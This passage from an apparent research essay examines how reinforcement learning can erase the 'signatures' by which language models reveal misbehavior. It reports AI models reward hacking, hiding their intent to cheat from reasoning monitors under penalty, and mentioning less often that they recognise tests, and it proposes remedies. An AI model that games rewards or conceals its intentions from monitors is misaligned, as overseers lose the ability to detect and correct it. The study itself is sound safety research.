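If misbehavior without the signature starts out rare, it spreads only slightly later under the exponential rule but much later under Geodesic's. Neither column includes the further delay before this silent variant first appears by chance. If each update draws on 1,000 misbehaving responses, a one-in-a-million variant appears in about one update in 1,000, and training cannot reinforce it until it appears. Still, developers should not rely on rarity alone, because a language model uses the same weights for every task. It may learn to omit the signature on tasks where omitting it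 is common, then do the same on tasks where that was rare.

Geodesic's simulations also show that if cheating is rare at the start of training, the model may take longer to learn to cheat but can still end up doing so. In one simulation, the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, so honest work earned an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earned 1. When cheating started out rare enough, the model learned honest work first, but with enough further training it switched to cheating.

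### Penalties on written reasoning

The best evidence concerns an unplanned signature, a model's habit of mentioning in its written reasoning that it is about to cheat. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a coding agent during training whenever a monitor reading its reasoning caught it planning to cheat. When the pressure was strong enough, the agent kept cheating at a substantial rate but stopped revealing its intention.

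Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its account of the run.

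During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. A developer who tracked only the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In terms of the selection model, the ratio of silent to open cheats rose about 4.5-fold, from 0.126 to 0.572, which would take 15 updates with d at 0.1. If the solution features are a fair measure of all cheating, silent cheats roughly quadrupled while open cheats fell by only about 10%. Cheating-related words fell much more, probably because the model used fewer words per mention or mentioned cheating less in responses that did not end up cheating. The coupling had weakened by the end but remained, since the model still mentioned nearly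 two thirds of its cheats.

When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a similar run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although other differences between the two small runs could also explain it. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The signature can weaken even without the penalty. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports experiments on coding, math and formal proofs with 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. On math and formal proofs, the models' reasoning became less revealing and a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. Both declines came sooner and were more severe when the reward included a penalty from the monitor. The penalty also slowed the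 growth of cheating, as in the early rows of the selection table, but the models learned to cheat and to hide it at the same time.

Other experiments have had better results. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes tests in which training penalized a model whenever a detector reading its activations raised an alarm. Some models became honest, and others learned to evade the detector. The outcome depended on the strength of the detector, the size of the penalty and how closely training kept the model to its original behavior.

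The selection model suggests why these settings matter. If a detector catches silent misbehavior almost as often as signaled misbehavior, d is close to zero. Keeping the model close to its original behavior limits how far silence can spread. Many training setups do this by charging the model a fee, β, for each unit of divergence from the original. The ideal result under such a fee is:

silent ÷ signaled = (silent ÷ signaled at the start) × exp(d ÷ β)

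Suppose d is 0.1 and silent misbehavior starts at 1% of the total. It ends at about 2.7% if β is 0.1, at 60% if β is 0.02, and at more than 99% if β is 0.01. Starting out rare gives lasting protection here, because the penalty stops silent misbehavior from growing instead of only slowing its growth. But the penalty also limits what the model can learn about the task, as a similar penalty did for the smaller models in Feng and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

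### A signature that earns no reward

A signature can also fade when no grader looks at it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can compare and test explanations that have mostly been verbal. The researchers checked the framework on several training setups.

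The exponential rule gives a simple version of one such pressure. If a share s of misbehaving responses carries the signature, then for small rewards one update changes that share by about:

change in s = s × (1 − s) × (average reward with the signature − average reward without it)

A signature can become rarer or more common even if it doesn't cause the difference in reward. Suppose a model's admissions make its responses longer, so responses that contain an admission hit a length limit more often and earn 0.03 less on average. The signature would fall from 90% of misbehavior to 50% in about 73 updates, even though nobody had penalized admissions. A signature that tends to accompany careful work could also spread without earning any reward itself.

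Even when the average rewards are equal, the signature may not be stable, because Geodesic's rule favors whichever variant is already more common. Suppose 30% of a model's responses cheat openly, 10% cheat silently, and 60% fail. Both kinds of cheating earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The score for open cheating then rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the score for silent cheating by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Open cheating's lead over silent cheating grows even though both earn the same reward. If the starting shares were reversed, the signature would fade.

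Geodesic also simulated training from random samples, as real training does. When two equally rewarded variants began equally common, some runs ended with mostly one and some with mostly the other, depending on which was sampled first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation between runs, which resembles the wide variation that Feng and colleagues found between otherwise identical runs. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, and says that experiments still need to test whether unrewarded traits persist.

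The Apollo framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, explains why. A trick learned for one task helps only with similar tasks, while thinking about the grader may help with all of them. In its simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if there were more environments. The relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's initial frequency multiplied the number of environments required by a roughly constant factor.

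If the signature is a warning that earns no reward, a model that has learned to consider what graders like may leave it out even on tasks where nobody ever penalized it. This inference is uncertain because *Physics of RL* assumes that a reward-seeking approach usually has an advantage in skill and that what the model learns through one approach does not improve the other. *Physics of RL* describes the second assumption as probably unrealistic.

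### When Claude mentioned tests less often

A natural signature can become rarer from one release to the next while what it indicates becomes more common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognized that they were being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite these results from Anthropic's account.

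| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests unprompted 88% as often as it recognized them when asked. For Opus 4.6, the figure was 5%. These ratios are a rough guide, because asking can lead a model to notice something it had overlooked while working. Still, a developer who saw only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

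The cause is not established. Training may have discouraged such remarks directly, or favored a style of reasoning that leaves them out. Opus 4.6 may also be better at answering questions about past conversations, even if it noticed no more tests as they happened. The uncertainty matters because developers use such remarks to decide whether good behavior in a test is likely to continue outside it.

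Training can remove one sign of recognition and preserve another, as it did in the model Donnelly and colleagues trained. Before training, 43% of Qwen3.5-27B's responses to TruthfulQA included a remark that the question looked like a test item. After training, 20% did, while 99.9% contained the planted section sign, which the training had protected.

The researchers then checked whether existing methods could detect the recognition from the model's activations. They tried ten probes, 22 measures based on translating activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods consistently did better than chance. The methods were built on the original Qwen, so they had no information about the marker. Donnelly and colleagues consider the setting easy in other respects because the model relied on obvious cues. So when a model stops mentioning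 something, current methods may not be able to tell from its activations whether it has also stopped recognizing it.

### Why a signature disappeared

Four causes can produce the same fall in alarms, and they call for different repairs.

| Cause | How it removes the signature | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty | The score drops when the signature appears | The signature survives in a matched run without the penalty |
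| Indirect pressure | Responses with the signature score worse for another reason | It fades when the reward depends only on the task |
| Forgetting | Later training changes weights that the signature relies on | It also fades after training on unrelated, harmless data |
| Deliberate concealment | The model leaves it out because it expects consequences | It returns when the model believes nobody will act on it |

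Google's comparison run is evidence that a direct penalty can weaken a signature. In the math and proof experiments, the reasoning became less revealing without any penalty. This suggests indirect pressure, but ruling out forgetting would require a control trained on unrelated data. Watermarks that fade during math fine-tuning are a clear case of forgetting, because the model got no reward for removing them.

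Deliberate concealment is the hardest to establish. It requires the model to know about the signature, expect it to have consequences and be able to leave it out. Models increasingly have this last ability. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed when the model came out because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. The ability is not evidence that a model uses it to hide anything, and a penalty can teach a model to omit the signature without the model planning to deceive.

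The test in the last row of the table also has weaknesses. A model that deliberately hides the signature may treat the assurance as false. A signature that returns under a new prompt may simply depend on context, like the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found only in prompts resembling the training data. The causes can also combine, since a penalty during training could teach a model a general habit of working out what its graders punish.

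### Keeping the signature out of the reward

The most direct remedy is to keep the signature from affecting any score. A program can delete a marker token from an answer before the grader reads it. Developers can ask about misbehavior in separate, unscored conversations, and keep an activation detector's readings out of training.

This removes the direct penalty but only some of the indirect pressure. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites evidence that supervising only a model's final output can make its reasoning less revealing, and that the effect carries over to other tasks. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a topic in its answers may avoid it in its reasoning too.

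Developers can also select against a signature without including it in the reward. If they train ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, that version may misbehave less, or it may only show the signature less often when it misbehaves. Filtering training data has a similar effect. Suppose a model produces 1,000 misbehaving responses, and 900 of them contain the signature. A developer who discards those 900 before training the next model removes 90% of the misbehavior, but the 100 misbehaving responses left in the training data all lack the signature.

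Filtering may also remove less misbehavior than this count suggests. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines traits that Gemini acquired from fine-tuning on another model's responses, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived workplace test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and their responses did not.

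The same finding is somewhat encouraging for signatures, because Engels and Nanda conclude that a behavior is easier to pass on to later models once developers have given it to a teacher model. A signature might therefore survive from one release to the next if a model that has it writes the training data. The developer would have to check that the signature still accompanies misbehavior in the new model, since a link between two behaviors is more complicated than a single trait.

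Developers can act on alarms without including them in the reward. If a model's reasoning shows that it passed a coding task by exploiting a flaw in the tests, the developer can fix the tests so that the exploit no longer earns a reward, whether or not the model mentions it. Penalizing the model for mentioning the exploit would leave the flaw in place and make the next cheat harder to find.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

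A developer can also reward the signature. The token scheme does this by scoring tagged misbehavior above untagged misbehavior that the grader catches. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tests a more general reward, based on the *mutual information* between the model's reasoning and its output:

I = uncertainty about the output given the prompt − uncertainty about the output given the prompt and the reasoning

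Suppose a model is equally likely to respond to a prompt with an honest solution or a cheat, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its output. The mutual information between its reasoning and its output is one bit if the reasoning makes clear which will follow, and zero if it gives no clue. Rewarding mutual information therefore favors reasoning that reveals what the model is about to do, without anyone having to label cheats.

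In the experiments, this reward kept the models' reasoning easy to monitor. Cheating on the coding task disappeared during training, cheating on math never started, and cheating on formal proofs was much rarer than under the task reward alone. Under this reward, mutual information and the monitor's accuracy stopped rising and falling together, so developers would need to track the accuracy separately. The method needs testing on larger models and on signatures other than written reasoning.

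### Installing the signature last

Another option is to train the signature after all other training, so that reinforcement learning can't remove it and no later training can make the model forget it. The developer can also use examples of misbehavior from the nearly finished model. This matters because monitors trained on cheating that researchers prompted may miss cheating that reinforcement learning produced, according to evidence cited in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout*.

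But a late signature gives no warning during the training in which misbehavior develops. It may also work less well, as Korbak and colleagues' labels did when added late. The developer must install and test the signature again after every later update to the model. The model is also most capable late in training, and if it already has a goal that the signature would expose, it has the most reason then to resist learning the signature.

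Geodesic's toy models support training the signature before reinforcement learning. In these models, when omitting the signature has an advantage of 0.1, a signature that accompanies 99% of misbehavior before reinforcement learning lasts about eight times as long as one that accompanies 90%. Developers could train the signature before reinforcement learning, measure it at intervals with planted misbehavior, and repeat the signature training at the end.

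### Making silence costly

The selection model suggests a third remedy, making the AI model lose ability when it drops the signature. Entangled watermarks apply a related idea to stolen models, and SEAM's coupled gradients apply one to harmful fine-tuning. For a misbehavior signature, the developer would want the task to depend on the same internal machinery that produces the signature.

If a model loses some ability when it stops signaling misbehavior, that loss will discourage silence only if it lowers the reward by more than silence raises it. If silence avoids a penalty of 0.1, a loss of ability that lowers the task score by 0.05 will not stop silence from spreading. The loss also has to affect the misbehavior itself. If a model that stops signaling sabotage gets worse only at poetry, training on code will not encourage it to keep signaling.

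Even if hiding the signature initially loses the model more reward than it gains, this may not last, because reinforcement learning also rewards the model for finding a way to do the task without the machinery it shares with the signature. Suppose hiding the signature avoids a penalty of 0.1 but initially lowers the task reward by 0.15. If training shrinks that loss by 0.001 per update, the two are equal after 50 updates, and the model then begins to hide the signature more often. Fine-tuning can weaken even entangled watermarks in a similar way. A developer could measure the remaining loss at each stage by suppressing the signature in a copy of the model and checking how far its task score falls.
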